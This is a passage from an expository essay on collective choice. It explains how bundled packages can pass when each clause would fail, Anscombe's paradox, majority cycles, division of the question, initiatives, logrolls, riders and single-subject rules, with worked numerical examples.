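# Bundling, unbundling and single-subject rules in collective choice

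## How a package can win when every part of it would lose

Bundling means putting several proposals to a single vote, and unbundling means giving each proposal its own vote. A legislature bundles when it passes a year's spending in one bill. Voters face a bundle when a referendum asks them to accept or reject a whole constitution, or when they choose between two party platforms. Many American states restrict bundling with a *single-subject rule*, which limits each bill or ballot measure to one subject. The same voters, with the same opinions, can accept a set of proposals in one vote but reject every one of them in separate votes.

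A town council might vote on whether to provide a library, a swimming pool and a night bus service. A *package* (or bundle) is several proposals that share one yes-or-no vote, such as a motion to approve all three projects. A *clause* is one proposal in a package that the council could have voted on separately, such as the pool. *Clause-by-clause voting* is a separate majority vote on each clause. The *status quo* is whatever stays in force if a proposal fails, such as the town having no pool. The *agenda setter* is the person or body that decides what comes to a vote and in what packages, such as a mayor who can call either one vote on all three projects or a separate vote on each.

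A *logroll* is a deal in which voters support each other's proposals, so that proposals with only minority support pass. For example, one councillor votes for a colleague's bridge, the colleague votes for the first councillor's school, and both projects pass. A *rider* is a clause that someone adds to a popular or necessary bill, such as a ban on street music added to the annual budget. It passes because the bill does, without any need to trade votes. An *omnibus bill* covers many matters, often unrelated, in one text, such as parking fines, school meals and the opening hours of the cemetery.

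### Five voters and three projects

Suppose the council has five members. Voters 1, 2 and 3 each want a different two of the three projects. Voters 4 and 5 want none.

| Voter | Library | Pool | Night bus | Package of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | for | for | against | for |
| 2 | for | against | for | for |
| 3 | against | for | for | for |
| 4 | against | against | against | against |
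| 5 | against | against | against | against |
| Result | fails 2–3 | fails 2–3 | fails 2–3 | passes 3–2 |

In separate votes, the library, the pool and the bus each get two votes in favor and three against, so all three fail. The mayor then calls a single vote on the whole package. Voter 1 opposes the bus but votes yes because the package also includes the library and the pool. Voters 2 and 3 each want two of the three projects as well, and they vote yes for the same reason. The package passes, and the town pays for three projects, each of which a majority of the council opposed.

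The pattern of opinions comes from *The Ostrogorski Paradox* (Kelly 1989), where the package is a candidate who wins the election despite taking the minority position on all three issues. The political scientists Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt described the effect in 1976 and named it the Ostrogorski paradox after Moisei Ostrogorski, a Russian critic of political parties, who had argued in 1902 that mixing issues in one contest leads to "all manner of mischief". The paradox does not require a small electorate. *Voting paradoxes and referenda* (Nurmi 1998) reproduces an example with three groups of 20 per cent of voters and one of 40 per cent, in which 60 per cent prefer one party on each issue but 60 per cent vote for the other party.

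Bundling can also defeat proposals that a majority wants. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) begins with the reverse of the case in the table. Three voters each oppose a different two of the three proposals, and two voters favour all three. Every proposal would pass alone by 3 to 2, but the package fails by the same margin.

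With three clauses, a group needs at least five voters for strict majorities to reject every clause yet accept the whole. Without voter 5, the council ties 2 to 2 on each project. Without voters 4 and 5, each project passes 2 to 1, so the town gets all three even though none of the remaining voters wanted all three. Grandi works through this last case, usually called the paradox of multiple elections, in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*.

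The package wins because most of the opposition is concentrated in two voters. Of the fifteen opinions in the table, nine are against and six are for. Three voters hold two favourable opinions each, just enough for them to support the package. Voters 4 and 5 hold three unfavourable opinions each, though two would have been enough to make them vote no. Miller (2015) points out in *Complexities of Majority Voting* that the same arithmetic applies to elections by district. If each voter is treated as a district of three people, a party with nine of the fifteen votes loses three of the five districts because its support is concentrated in the other two. In the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2016, the candidate with the most popular votes likewise lost in the electoral college.

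Separate tallies do not show this clustering. If voters 1 and 2 wanted all three projects and the other three voters wanted none, each project would again fail by 2 to 3, but so would the package. Saari and Sieberg (2001), in *The Sum of the Parts Can Violate the Whole*, trace all these puzzles to this loss of information. A tally for each clause records how many people favour it, but not which combinations they favour. A vote on the package loses different information, because the package can pass by 3 to 2 whether every clause is popular or none is.

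### Anscombe's paradox

In 1976, the same year as Rae and Daudt's article, the British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe published an observation that casts doubt on the idea that separate votes give the real verdict and the package distorts it. We can see it in the same table by counting by voter instead of by project.

| Voter | Clauses lost after separate votes | Clauses lost if the package passes |
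|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 9 |

After separate votes, voter 1 has lost on the library and the pool and got the preferred result only on the bus. Voters 2 and 3 have also lost twice each. So three of the five voters lost two of the three votes, although a majority made every decision. Plus Magazine gives a household example in which Ali, Bob and Carla each want two of three things (decorating the house, tidying the garden, buying a television) and two others want none. Again, three of the five members lose two of the three votes.

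Miller finds this less surprising on reflection, because a different majority rejected each project. Voters 3, 4 and 5 rejected the library, voters 2, 4 and 5 the pool, and voters 1, 4 and 5 the bus. That explanation is right, but voters 1 to 3 still get none of the projects when each is voted on separately.

The totals in the bottom row favour separate votes. Clause-by-clause voting always minimises the number of overruled opinions, since the smaller side loses on each clause. It does not always minimise the number of people who lose on most clauses. In the example, it overrules six opinions and leaves three people dissatisfied on most clauses, while the package overrules nine opinions and leaves two people dissatisfied on every clause. Both procedures can be described as following the majority, because clause-by-clause voting counts opinions on each clause and the package vote counts people.

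The two paradoxes coincide in this table because the package is the exact opposite of what separate votes produce. Miller notes that each can also occur without the other. Nurmi reprints an example from Carl Wagner in which separate votes pass two clauses and reject one, and three of the five voters lose on two of the three. This is Anscombe's paradox, but a package of all three clauses would pass by 4 to 1, which agrees with the separate votes on two of them. Grandi gives a three-voter case in which a package fails by 2 to 1 although two of its three clauses would pass on their own, and no voter loses more than one of the separate votes. Writers also define the paradoxes differently. Baharav and colleagues use "Ostrogorski's paradox" when any other combination of clauses beats the clause-by-clause result, and "Anscombe's paradox" when the exact opposite combination beats it.

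### What the example takes for granted

Voter 1 votes yes to the package because they like two of the projects and dislike only one. This assumes that all three projects matter equally to voter 1. If voter 1 dislikes the bus more than they like the library and the pool combined, they vote no and the package fails by 2 to 3. A voter's *intensity* is how much they care about a clause, regardless of which side they take. Miller suggests testing it by asking which of two issues the voter would choose to win if they could win only one.

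Unequal intensity can defeat a package, but it can also let one pass when each of its parts would fail. Miller has an example with three voters and two issues, which can be restated for the council. One voter wants only the bridge, another wants only the school, and the third wants neither. The first two each care more about getting their own project than about blocking the other. Each project fails by 1 to 2 on its own, but the two together pass by 2 to 1 because both of these voters support the package. Miller calls this a "coalition of minorities", and logrolls usually rely on one. Whether the gains to the two outweigh the loss to the third is a separate dispute.

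If voters give every clause equal weight, a package of two clauses cannot pass when each would fail alone. A voter who likes one clause and dislikes the other has no reason to vote either way on the pair, so only those who like both or dislike both vote. If each clause has a majority against it, the people who dislike both must outnumber the people who like both, and the package fails. This is why the five-voter example needs a third clause. It is also the more unsettling of the two examples, because the reversal happens even though no voter feels more strongly about one project than another.

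The table also assumes *separable preferences*, meaning that a voter's view of one clause does not depend on what happens to the others. Voter 1's "for" in the library column has to hold whether or not the town builds the pool, and often it would not. Miller mentions public works that have little value unless both are built, and others that are close substitutes, so that building one removes most of the reason to build the other. Separability is a strong condition even with only two yes-or-no clauses. A voter can rank the four possible outcomes in 24 ways without ties, and only eight of those rankings are separable. A voter who sees the clauses as linked cannot fill in the table without knowing how the other votes went.

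Finally, the example assumes that everyone votes sincerely, that is, in line with their preferences. Suppose voters 1, 2 and 3 agreed beforehand to support all three projects in the separate votes. Each project would then pass by 3 to 2, the same outcome as passing the package. Splitting a bill therefore still allows a bargain but makes it harder to enforce, because voter 1 can promise to support the bus and then vote against it.

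### The cycle underneath

In a *majority cycle*, one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet, the French Enlightenment philosopher, discovered that this can happen even when every voter ranks the options consistently. Suppose three voters rank the options, from best to worst, ABC, BCA and CAB. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 2 to 1, so whichever option the group picks, a majority prefers another.

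The council is caught in such a cycle:

- The package of all three projects beats the status quo by 3 to 2.
- The library and the pool without the bus beat the full package by 3 to 2, because the two options differ only over the bus, and voters 1, 4 and 5 oppose it.
- The status quo beats the library and the pool by 2 to 1. Voters 4 and 5 prefer the status quo and voter 1 prefers the two projects, while voters 2 and 3 find each option right on one project out of three and abstain.

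A cycle arises whenever a package beats the status quo but each of its parts would lose on its own. Three projects allow eight combinations, including the status quo, in which none goes ahead. Each of the other seven includes an unpopular project, so it loses to the same combination without that project. The status quo loses to the full package. Every option therefore loses to some other option, and anyone who keeps moving from an option to one that beats it must eventually return to an earlier one. Kelly proved in 1989 that the Ostrogorski paradox always has this consequence when there are three issues, and conjectured the same for larger odd numbers. The argument above works for any number of projects. Baharav and colleagues briefly set out its main step and credit the observation to Gilbert Laffond and Jean Lainé.

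The cycle means that the council has no stable outcome. If it votes clause by clause and rejects everything, a disappointed member can move the whole package and win. If the package stands, another member can move to strike out the bus and also win. The final result depends on the order of the votes, how the clauses are grouped, and when the voting stops, all of which the agenda setter controls. Nurmi's *Compound Majority Paradoxes* therefore treats the whole group as problems of the agenda, meaning how issues come before the voters. The example cannot show how often real opinions follow this pattern, which is an empirical question.

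People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what to do, and they hold four main views. The oldest is that everything should be split, so that no clause passes against a majority. In a similar spirit, Ostrogorski (1910), in *Democracy and the Party System*, wanted citizens to stop using the party as a "wholesale contractor" and to form a separate organisation for each question. Others would allow packages, because a package lets people give way on what matters little to them in return for what matters a lot. A third group would split only what voters can judge separately and keep together the clauses whose value depends on one another. The last group would change the ballot so that it records how strongly people feel, for example with storable votes, which people can save for the questions they care about, or with quadratic voting, in which they buy votes out of a fixed allowance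 of credits.

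## The case for voting on each clause separately

A law binds the people who voted against it, and the usual democratic justification is that more people wanted it than did not. According to the oldest of the four views, each law must pass this test by itself. The council's package passed by 3 to 2, but there was no majority for the library, the pool or the night bus on its own. Defenders of separate votes hold that no voter should have to accept one law to get another, as voter 1 did by accepting the bus.

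Jones, Chervenak and Christakis (2023), in *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas*, turn this standard into a score. They count the clauses on which the package vote agrees with separate votes, subtract those on which it disagrees, and divide by the number of clauses. The council's package scores −1, the worst possible. Their second score measures how many individual opinions the result satisfies, and it can conflict with the first. In one of their examples, a package passes with eight favourable opinions against seven, although only one of its three clauses has a majority. By the second score, passing the package was better than rejecting it. Separate votes would have done better still, because passing only the popular clause overrules five opinions instead of seven.

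### Ostrogorski's leagues

Ostrogorski, who had spent years studying parties in Britain and the United States, thought that party platforms forced voters to accept a bundle of positions at every election. The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset summarises his argument in the encyclopedia entry *Ostrogorskii, Moisei IA*. People form a party to promote a principle they share. The party then acquires professional politicians, who need money and dependable voters and cannot recruit supporters afresh for each election. They adjust the party's principles to keep the organisation together, and supporters who joined over one question follow the party on all the others. Kimball's abridgement of Ostrogorski's 1902 book, in *Moisei Yakovlevich Ostrogorskii*, extends the argument to Congress, where members with no principles in common could agree only through deals.

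Ostrogorski wanted to replace parties with leagues, each of which would dissolve once its question was settled. A citizen could campaign for lower tariffs alongside people they opposed over alcohol. Lipset considers this unrealistic, because in practice the check on party bosses came from other organisations, such as the opposing party, factions within the party and trade unions. *M. Ya. Ostrogorskii's Liberal Utopia* (Andreev, 2012) also treats the plan as a utopia. Even with leagues, citizens would still elect one representative who votes on everything, so later proposals for unbundling have concentrated on how votes take place.

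### Dividing the question

Parliamentary procedure has long allowed packages to be split through *division of the question*. Under *Robert's Rules of Order*, a widely used American manual for running meetings, a single member can require the chair to split a motion that joins independent resolutions on different subjects. Applied to a whole motion, division produces clause-by-clause voting. The statistician Joseph Kadane examined a milder use, in which an assembly keeps the whole package under consideration but votes separately on each change that an amendment would make to it.

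The "majority package" takes the majority's side on every clause. For the council, that means building nothing. In *On division of the question*, Kadane (1972) proved that if the chair divides all amendments automatically, the majority package is the only one that defeats every amendment. From any other starting package, some series of successful amendments leads to it.

The result requires that preferences are separable and that members vote sincerely, which rules out logrolling and voting tactically in anticipation of what others will do. If a clause has more than two options, such as several possible tax rates, Kadane also assumes that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be ordered so that no voter ranks a middle option below both of its neighbours. Yes-or-no clauses meet that condition automatically. He drops the condition in an appendix, but the procedure then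 sometimes ends with a set of packages instead of one. Finally, the chair must divide amendments without waiting for a request. A right to demand division is not enough, for a reason explained below.

The proof is short when every clause is a yes-or-no question and there are no ties. With separable preferences, people vote on a change to one clause based only on what they think of that clause. Any such change to the majority package fails because a majority prefers each clause as it is. Any other package has at least one clause on the minority's side, and a majority will vote to reverse that clause. Repeating this for each such clause produces the majority package.

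This is consistent with the Ostrogorski paradox, in which building all three projects beats building nothing by 3 to 2. If the motion is to build nothing and a member moves to build all three instead, the chair divides the amendment into three votes, and each fails by 2 to 3. If the council starts with all three projects, it strikes them out one at a time by majority vote, although building nothing would lose to the full package in a direct vote. Division stops this cycle by preventing that direct vote. Jones and colleagues summarise Kadane as showing that the majority package becomes the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in a direct vote. That is too strong, because the council's majority package is to build nothing, which would lose to building all three.

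Without automatic division, Kadane can prove only that the majority package either beats every other package or belongs to a cycle whose members beat every package outside it. That cycle can contain every possible package, in which case the result rules none of them out.

Kadane also looked at nine American states that put constitutional revisions to their voters between 1967 and 1969. Five states submitted a single package, and voters rejected all five. The other four submitted a total of 37 separate parts, and voters approved 35. His explanation is that most voters wanted reform, but each provision had a few fierce opponents, who could combine against a package but not against separate parts. Nine cases are few, and the states chose how to submit their revisions, so something other than the form of the vote may explain the difference. If he is right, though, splitting the revisions helped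 the majority prevail over the people who cared most about each provision.

### Taking one issue out of an election

Even if a legislature votes on every clause separately, voters in an election must still choose between candidates who each hold positions on several issues. Besley and Coate (2008), in *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives*, argue that this is a reason to have initiatives, which are proposals that citizens put on the ballot by collecting signatures. In their model, two parties compete over public spending and a regulation that most citizens want, and each voter has only one vote to express a view on both.

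The majority can lose, as in a hypothetical electorate of 100 voters where 52 want high spending and 48 want low spending. Seventy want the regulation but choose between candidates on spending alone. The other 30 oppose it and care more about it than about spending; 16 of them want high spending and 14 want low spending. If both candidates oppose the regulation, the high-spending candidate wins by 52 to 48. If only the high-spending candidate supports it, the 16 switch sides and that candidate loses by 36 to 64. If only the low-spending candidate supports it, the 14 switch sides and that candidate loses by 34 to 66. Neither candidate gains by supporting the regulation, so it fails although 70 voters want it. An initiative on the regulation alone would pass by 70 to 30.

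This is one of three cases that Besley and Coate analyse. In another, the parties take the positions of their own majorities, and the outcome on regulation depends on which party wins the contest over spending. In the third, an interest group opposed to the regulation pays for campaigning. Initiatives make the majority's preferred outcome more likely in all three cases but do not guarantee it, partly because the interest group can also spend money on the initiative campaign. Besley and Coate add that their conclusion supports initiatives only to the extent that people think policy on a single issue should stay close to majority opinion.

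In the United States, 26 states allow initiatives or veto referendums, in which citizens petition for a vote to repeal a law. Matsusaka (2025) describes the benefit of these votes much like Besley and Coate do, as letting voters overrule a representative on one issue and still keep that representative for the rest. The possibility of a vote may also influence legislators before anyone starts collecting signatures.

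There is good evidence that ordinary representation often fails to follow majority opinion, which leaves room for initiatives to help. In *Popular Control of Public Policy*, Matsusaka compared ten prominent issues across the fifty states and found that policy matched majority opinion 59 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent expected from random choices. A match was 18 to 19 per cent more likely where direct democracy was available. Matsusaka (2024) used veto referendums to compare legislators with their own districts on the same laws. Across 4,094 votes on 32 laws, legislators sided with their district's majority 66 per cent of the time. Someone had thought these laws worth challenging, so the figure may be lower than it would be for legislation in general.

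It is less clear how much of the gap initiatives close. Matsusaka (2012) used nine issues to try to separate the effect of passing initiatives from the effect of having them available, and found the first several times larger. That suggests voters have to use initiatives to get most of the benefit. By contrast, Poliscidata's *Direct Democracy Doesn't Change How Public Opinion and Policy Align in States* summarises a study in which initiatives made no fundamental difference to the match between opinion and policy. That study measured how liberal state policy was overall, whereas Besley and Coate's argument is about single issues. A state's policies can roughly match opinion overall even if many of them do not match it individually, so the two findings may be compatible. All of this work compares states with and without initiatives, which may differ in other ways that matter.

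An obvious worry about ballot measures is that wealthy groups can sway the vote by spending on campaigns. Corporations contributed $2.0 billion of the $4.2 billion spent on California ballot measure campaigns between 2000 and 2020. Matsusaka replies that wealthy groups have more ways to influence legislators than voters, such as lobbying and campaign contributions. He also cites a study of more than a century of state initiatives, in which proposals against business interests were much more common than proposals in their favour.

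### Three popular proposals that leave everyone worse off

The most serious objection to clause-by-clause voting is that it can leave every voter worse off, even when money, tactics and ignorance play no part. Suppose three voters consider three proposals. Each voter gains 1 from two of them and loses 3 from the other, and each loses from a different one. If they vote on the proposals separately, each passes by two votes to one, and every voter ends up with a net loss of 1.

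| Voter | Proposal A | Proposal B | Proposal C | Total if all pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | +1 | −3 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | −3 | −1 |
| Result | passes 2–1 | passes 2–1 | passes 2–1 | |

Each proposal takes 3 from one voter and gives a total of 2 to the other two. It still passes, because majority voting does not take account of the size of gains and losses. After all three proposals pass, every voter ends at −1 and would rather have passed nothing. This is not Anscombe's paradox, because every voter is on the winning side in two of the three votes.

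Kadane himself gave a similar example, in which each proposal taxes one voter a dollar and pays thirty cents to each of the other two. It shows why he needed automatic division. If a member moves to drop all three proposals, everyone favours the motion, so nobody asks the chair to divide it and it passes unanimously. Automatic division turns it into three votes, each of which fails by 1 to 2, leaving the group with an outcome that nobody wants. But division on request doesn't solve the problem either. Once the group has dropped everything, a member can move to restore proposal A, which passes by 2 to 1, and then B and C can return in the same way. Kadane suggested that the committee's best course might be to adjourn, which would solve the problem if it did so right after dropping all three.

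Economists call an outcome *Pareto optimal* if no alternative would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. In *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting*, Özkal-Sanver and Sanver (2003) asked whether some other rule for deciding each proposal could guarantee such outcomes. They considered rules that treat all voters alike and apply in the same way to every proposal, and allowed voters any separable preferences. With three or more proposals, or an even number of voters, no such rule guarantees a Pareto optimal outcome. Suppose, for example, that each proposal needs unanimous support, and that each of three voters loses 1 from a different proposal and gains 3 from each of the other two. Nothing passes, although everyone would be 5 better off if all three proposals did.

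Their proof depends on whether the final outcome matches any voter's complete list of preferences. If it does, that voter has their favourite outcome and would be worse off with any change. If it matches nobody's list, every voter has lost on at least one proposal, and each might care about that proposal enough to prefer the outcome with every result reversed. With two proposals and an odd number of voters, majority rule avoids this problem, because each winning side contains more than half the voters, so at least one voter must be on both and get both results they wanted. No other rule of the kind they considered avoids the problem even in this case.

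Benoît and Kornhauser (2009), in *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral*, extended the result to rules that give some voters more weight or treat different proposals differently. Their model is of elections for several seats, but a proposal in a referendum can be treated as a seat contested by "for" and "against". With at least three seats and at least two candidates for each, the only seat-by-seat rule that always gives a Pareto optimal result is dictatorship, under which one voter's first choice wins every seat. The same holds with two seats if one of them has three or more candidates. This is because the ballots don't record which proposals matter most to each voter. A voter who wants both the library and the pool, but would choose the library if only one were possible, casts the same two votes as a neighbour with the opposite priority, so no method of counting can tell them apart.

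Defenders of clause-by-clause voting can accept all of this and still dispute its importance. The theorems show that bad outcomes are possible, but Özkal-Sanver and Sanver leave open how often they occur. They also point out that the problem disappears if every voter gives every proposal equal weight. Majority votes then overrule the fewest opinions possible, so there can't be another outcome that everyone prefers, because it would have to overrule even fewer. Everyone prefers to pass nothing only if each voter's losses add up to more than that voter's gains, which in the table requires each voter's loss to be more than 2.

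Packaging the proposals does not remove the difficulty, because someone has to decide what goes into the package. A package of A, B and C would fail unanimously, which is the right result. But if the chair packages only A and B and leaves C on its own, the package fails by 1 to 2 and C passes by 2 to 1. Voter 3 then loses 3 while the others gain 1 each. The total loss is smaller than under separate votes, but the chair has chosen who loses, and could have chosen voter 1 or voter 2 by leaving out a different proposal.

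## The case for packages as compromise

When three popular proposals left everyone worse off, each voter would have given up two gains of 1 to avoid a loss of 3, but separate votes gave them no way to make that trade. A minority that cares a great deal about one question has the same problem. Fifty-one people who would mildly enjoy a new reservoir can outvote 49 whose farms it would flood, every time the question comes up. Defenders of packages want to let the 49 bargain with their votes on other questions.

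The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock built a theory of politics on such bargains in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *Simple Majority Voting* (on Econlib), they compare a person who passionately opposes a measure with one who slightly favours it. Their votes cancel out, although both would gain if the opponent could offer the supporter a vote on something else in exchange. They also imagine a proposal to deny Southern Democrats free radio time. It might win a national referendum, but it would have no chance in Congress, where the minority's supporters would promise votes on other bills to anyone who helped defeat it.

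Trading changes a result only when the minority feels more strongly than the majority, since members of the majority can make counter-offers. Buchanan and Tullock also distinguish open trading from implicit logrolling. Open trading suits small assemblies whose members vote publicly on one measure after another. In implicit logrolling, a party or the drafter of a ballot measure combines policies so that people who care about one of them will put up with the rest. Nobody has to make or keep a promise, so it can work even in a large electorate that votes in secret.

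### A package that everyone wants

Suppose three voters consider three projects. Each project is worth 3 to one voter and costs each of the other two 1.

| Voter | Project A | Project B | Project C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | −1 | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| Result | fails 1–2 | fails 1–2 | fails 1–2 | passes 3–0 |

Every project fails in separate votes, leaving everyone at 0, but the package passes unanimously and everyone gains 1. We can call this an improvement without weighing one person's gain against another's, because all three voters prefer the package to nothing. This is the best case for packages, and a strict rule of separate votes would prevent it unless the voters trusted one another to support all three projects in turn.

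The bargain is fragile, though, because voters 1 and 2 would do better to leave out project C. A package of only A and B would give them 2 each, leave voter 3 with a loss of 2, and still pass by 2 to 1. The trade can therefore exclude the minority it was supposed to help. If every party has a veto, as in many negotiations between governments, voter 3 can block the smaller package.

### The same trade with worse numbers

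Now suppose that each project is worth 5 to one voter and costs each of the others 3.

| Voter | Project A | Project B | Project C | A and B | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | −3 | −3 | +2 | −1 |
| 2 | −3 | +5 | −3 | +2 | −1 |
| 3 | −3 | −3 | +5 | −6 | −1 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Result | fails 1–2 | fails 1–2 | fails 1–2 | passes 2–1 | fails 0–3 |

No project is worth its cost, and voters rightly reject each one when they vote on it separately. But voters 1 and 2 can pass A and B as a package. They gain 2 each and voter 3 loses 6, for a total loss of 2.

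The two cases differ in how large the gain is relative to the cost. Suppose each project brings one of three voters a gain of *g* and costs each of the other two *c*. A project is worth building when *g* is more than 2*c*, but two voters profit from packaging their projects whenever *g* is more than *c*, because each bears the cost of only one other project. If *g* is between *c* and 2*c*, the package passes and does harm. In larger groups with an odd number of voters, a bare majority can also profit from projects that bring their owners just over half of what they cost everyone else.

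Buchanan and Tullock recognized that vote trading can lead to overspending, and their main example shows how. A hundred farmers share the cost of repairing local roads, each of which serves four or five of them. In separate votes, no road gets repaired. If the farmers trade votes, each makes deals with enough others to form a majority, weighing the repair of their own road against the taxes for the roads in those deals. But everyone also pays for the deals that other farmers make, so the township spends more on every road than the people who live along it would think worthwhile if they counted the full cost. Buchanan and Tullock still thought trading could be better than separate votes where a minority cared intensely about good roads and the majority barely minded the expense.

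In the table, a single package of all three projects fails unanimously, but voters who trade piece by piece can still end up building all three. Suppose the town builds each project in two stages, each with half the benefit and half the cost. Voters 1 and 2 trade support for the first stages of A and B. Each gains 1, and voter 3 loses 3. Voters 1 and 3 then make the same deal over the second stage of A and the first of C, and voters 2 and 3 over the second stages of B and C. Every trade benefits both voters who make it, but after all three trades each voter has gained 1 twice and lost 3 once, for a total of −1.

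Riker and Brams introduced this trap in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1973). *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) reproduces their example, which has three voters and six bills. In separate votes, all six bills would pass and give each voter a payoff of 2. Instead, each pair of voters trades votes to defeat two of the bills, which raises each trader's payoff by 2 and lowers the third voter's by 6. After three trades, every bill has failed and each voter's payoff is 0. A voter who foresees this still has reason to trade. In the staged version above, a voter who refuses both deals while the other two trade ends at −3 instead of −1.

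Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trading is probably good for society, but that it causes trouble when everyone does it systematically. An agenda setter can also produce the bad result without any trades. Casella and Macé describe a model by Odilon Câmara and Jon Eguia in which the agenda setter cuts projects into pieces and packages them so that a different majority supports each bill. With the stages above, this produces three bills that each pass by 2 to 1.

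### Every successful logroll implies a cycle

In the bad case, the majority votes form a cycle, with each vote decided 2 to 1. Building both projects beats building nothing, because voters 1 and 2 gain. Building only A beats building both, because voters 1 and 3 would rather not pay for B. Building nothing beats building only A, because voters 2 and 3 would rather not pay for A. The good case contains the same cycle, so a cycle does not show that a trade is harmful.

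In the 1970s, Peter Bernholz, Thomas Schwartz and others proved a general link between logrolls and cycles. If preferences are separable, there are no ties, and a majority prefers the result of a trade to the result of sincere separate votes, then no option beats every other in a direct vote, and majority preferences run in a cycle. Koehler (1975), in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox*, called the conditions for vote trading and for a cyclical majority logically equivalent.

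The proof extends the earlier argument that the town council's majority preferences cycle. When preferences are separable, only the clause-by-clause result could beat every other option. If a logroll succeeds, a majority prefers another package to that result, so no option beats every other. Conversely, if no option beats every other, some package beats the clause-by-clause result, and a majority would gain by agreeing on it. How strongly people feel about each clause affects how they rank packages, but the proof uses only the rankings.

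The theorem assumes separable preferences. Without them, voters may reject each half of a bridge on its own and still prefer the whole bridge to every alternative, with no cycle. The theorem also does not cover a trade that benefits only two members of a large committee, because no majority prefers the result. Casella and Macé note that with more than three voters and more than two proposals, trading can move the outcome away from an option that would have beaten every other.

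Tullock claimed that logrolling would lead a group to the option that beats all others, if there is one. With separable preferences, sincere separate votes already produce that option, so trading can't improve on them in this respect. But whenever a logroll could succeed, some majority would like to undo the result of the separate votes, and some majority would like to undo the result of the logroll, as in the council's cycle. We therefore can't choose between the two results by appealing to the majority, and the case for packages has to rest on how much people gain and lose.

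### Why put the bargain in one act?

In *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* (2006), the legal scholar Michael Gilbert argues that putting a whole bargain in one act is better than trading votes across separate bills. With separate bills, a colleague may break a promise, or the second half of the deal may never reach a vote. In one act, both sides give and receive at the same time. Experiments by Urs Fischbacher and Simeon Schudy, which Casella and Macé summarise, suggest that the risk is real. Participants who voted in sequence on proposals that favoured different people approved the early ones more often than the late ones.

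A single act also makes the bargain easier to see. Gilbert imagines that San Franciscans strongly want the state to legalise one business practice and mildly want it to legalise another. Only the second would pass on its own. Their representative gets the first through by agreeing to vote against the second. If the practices are in separate bills, her constituents can see that she voted against something they like, but not what she got in return. They can see and judge the exchange if one act allows the first practice and forbids the second. Gilbert also cites legal scholar Clayton Gillette's argument that legislators with something to hide have good reason to spread a deal over several bills, so a ban on logrolls within one bill would tend to block the more defensible ones.

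This assumes that people know what is in the act, but even legislators may not know what is in a long omnibus bill. Gilbert therefore wants courts to require that a bill's title give notice of all the issues the bill covers.

### Logrolls and riders

Many judges and scholars have treated riders as a kind of logroll. Gilbert thinks riders are different and worse, and illustrates this with a ten-member legislature. Three members sit on a committee that decides which bills reach the floor, and the other seven cannot amend those bills. Everyone wants measure A, but only the committee members want measure B.

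| | A alone | B alone | A with B attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 7 other members | +5 | −4 | +1 |
| Each of the 3 committee members | +3 | +5 | +8 |
| Total | 44 | −13 | 31 |

The committee attaches B to A, and all ten members vote for the package because it is better than nothing. The seven get nothing in return for accepting B, because the committee members also wanted A and would have sent it out anyway. Unlike a logroll, which leaves a majority better off than it would be without a deal, this rider leaves a majority worse off than if the committee had sent out A alone.

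Whether a clause is a rider or part of a logroll depends on how it got into the bill, not on whether it does good. If B were worth 10 to each committee member instead of 5, attaching it would raise the total from 44 to 46, but it would still be a rider. A logroll can also do great harm to people outside it. Gilbert thinks courts cannot measure these effects case by case, so they should allow all logrolls and strike down every bill with a rider.

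He trusts logrolls partly because he thinks voters will notice and punish the most damaging ones, while nothing limits the benefits of good ones. He also argues that legislators would have banned trading if it systematically hurt them, because people who can cooperate to trade can cooperate to stop. This second argument is less convincing after Riker and Brams, because two legislators are enough for a trade, but a ban needs a majority of the chamber, and anyone who stops trading alone loses by it.

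To find riders, a court would first divide the bill into components, keeping together provisions that depend on one another, such as a tax and the spending it pays for. It would then ask whether a majority would vote for each component separately, *assuming that all legislators keep their promises*. Popular components pass on their merits, and logrolled components pass because legislators promised to support them. A rider fails because most legislators dislike it and nobody agreed to vote for it.

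Courts have to reconstruct votes that never took place, which is difficult. Gilbert suggests several kinds of evidence. A clause that members added on the floor cannot be a rider, because a majority voted to add it. A bill that the floor could not amend deserves more suspicion. Legislators could also protect a bill by voting unanimously not to divide the question. But many state legislatures keep few records of their debates, and legislators have reason to misstate what they wanted. Once courts accept promises as a defence, a committee's allies can claim afterwards that they made promises.

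A deeper problem is that B's classification can depend on a threat. Gilbert accepts that if the committee had refused to release A until the others agreed to B, then B would be part of a logroll, even though the bill and the votes for it would be the same. B is a rider only because the committee would have released A anyway, which outsiders can hardly know and the committee has good reason to deny. Under this test, a committee could add B by refusing to release a popular bill without it, but not by quietly inserting it.

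Gilbert considers another objection, that riders are part of a larger bargain in which members let committee leaders add pet clauses because the leaders run the legislature. He replies that this would excuse any number of riders, and that leaders must at some point exceed what the others agreed to. That seems right, but it means that some riders may be within the bargain, and his test cannot identify them.

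### Experiments on packages and trades

Packaging may also win support by changing how people see a policy's losses. Milkman, Mazza and colleagues (2012), in *Policy bundling to overcome loss aversion*, started from the finding that people tend to give losses more weight than equal gains. They wrote pairs of hypothetical bills in which each bill's gains more than covered the other's losses. One bill would create parks, which would save 60,000 acres of forest but eliminate 100 jobs in Community X. The other would open parks in Community Y to logging, which would destroy 50,000 acres but create 125 jobs. Together they would save a net 10,000 acres and add a net 25 jobs.

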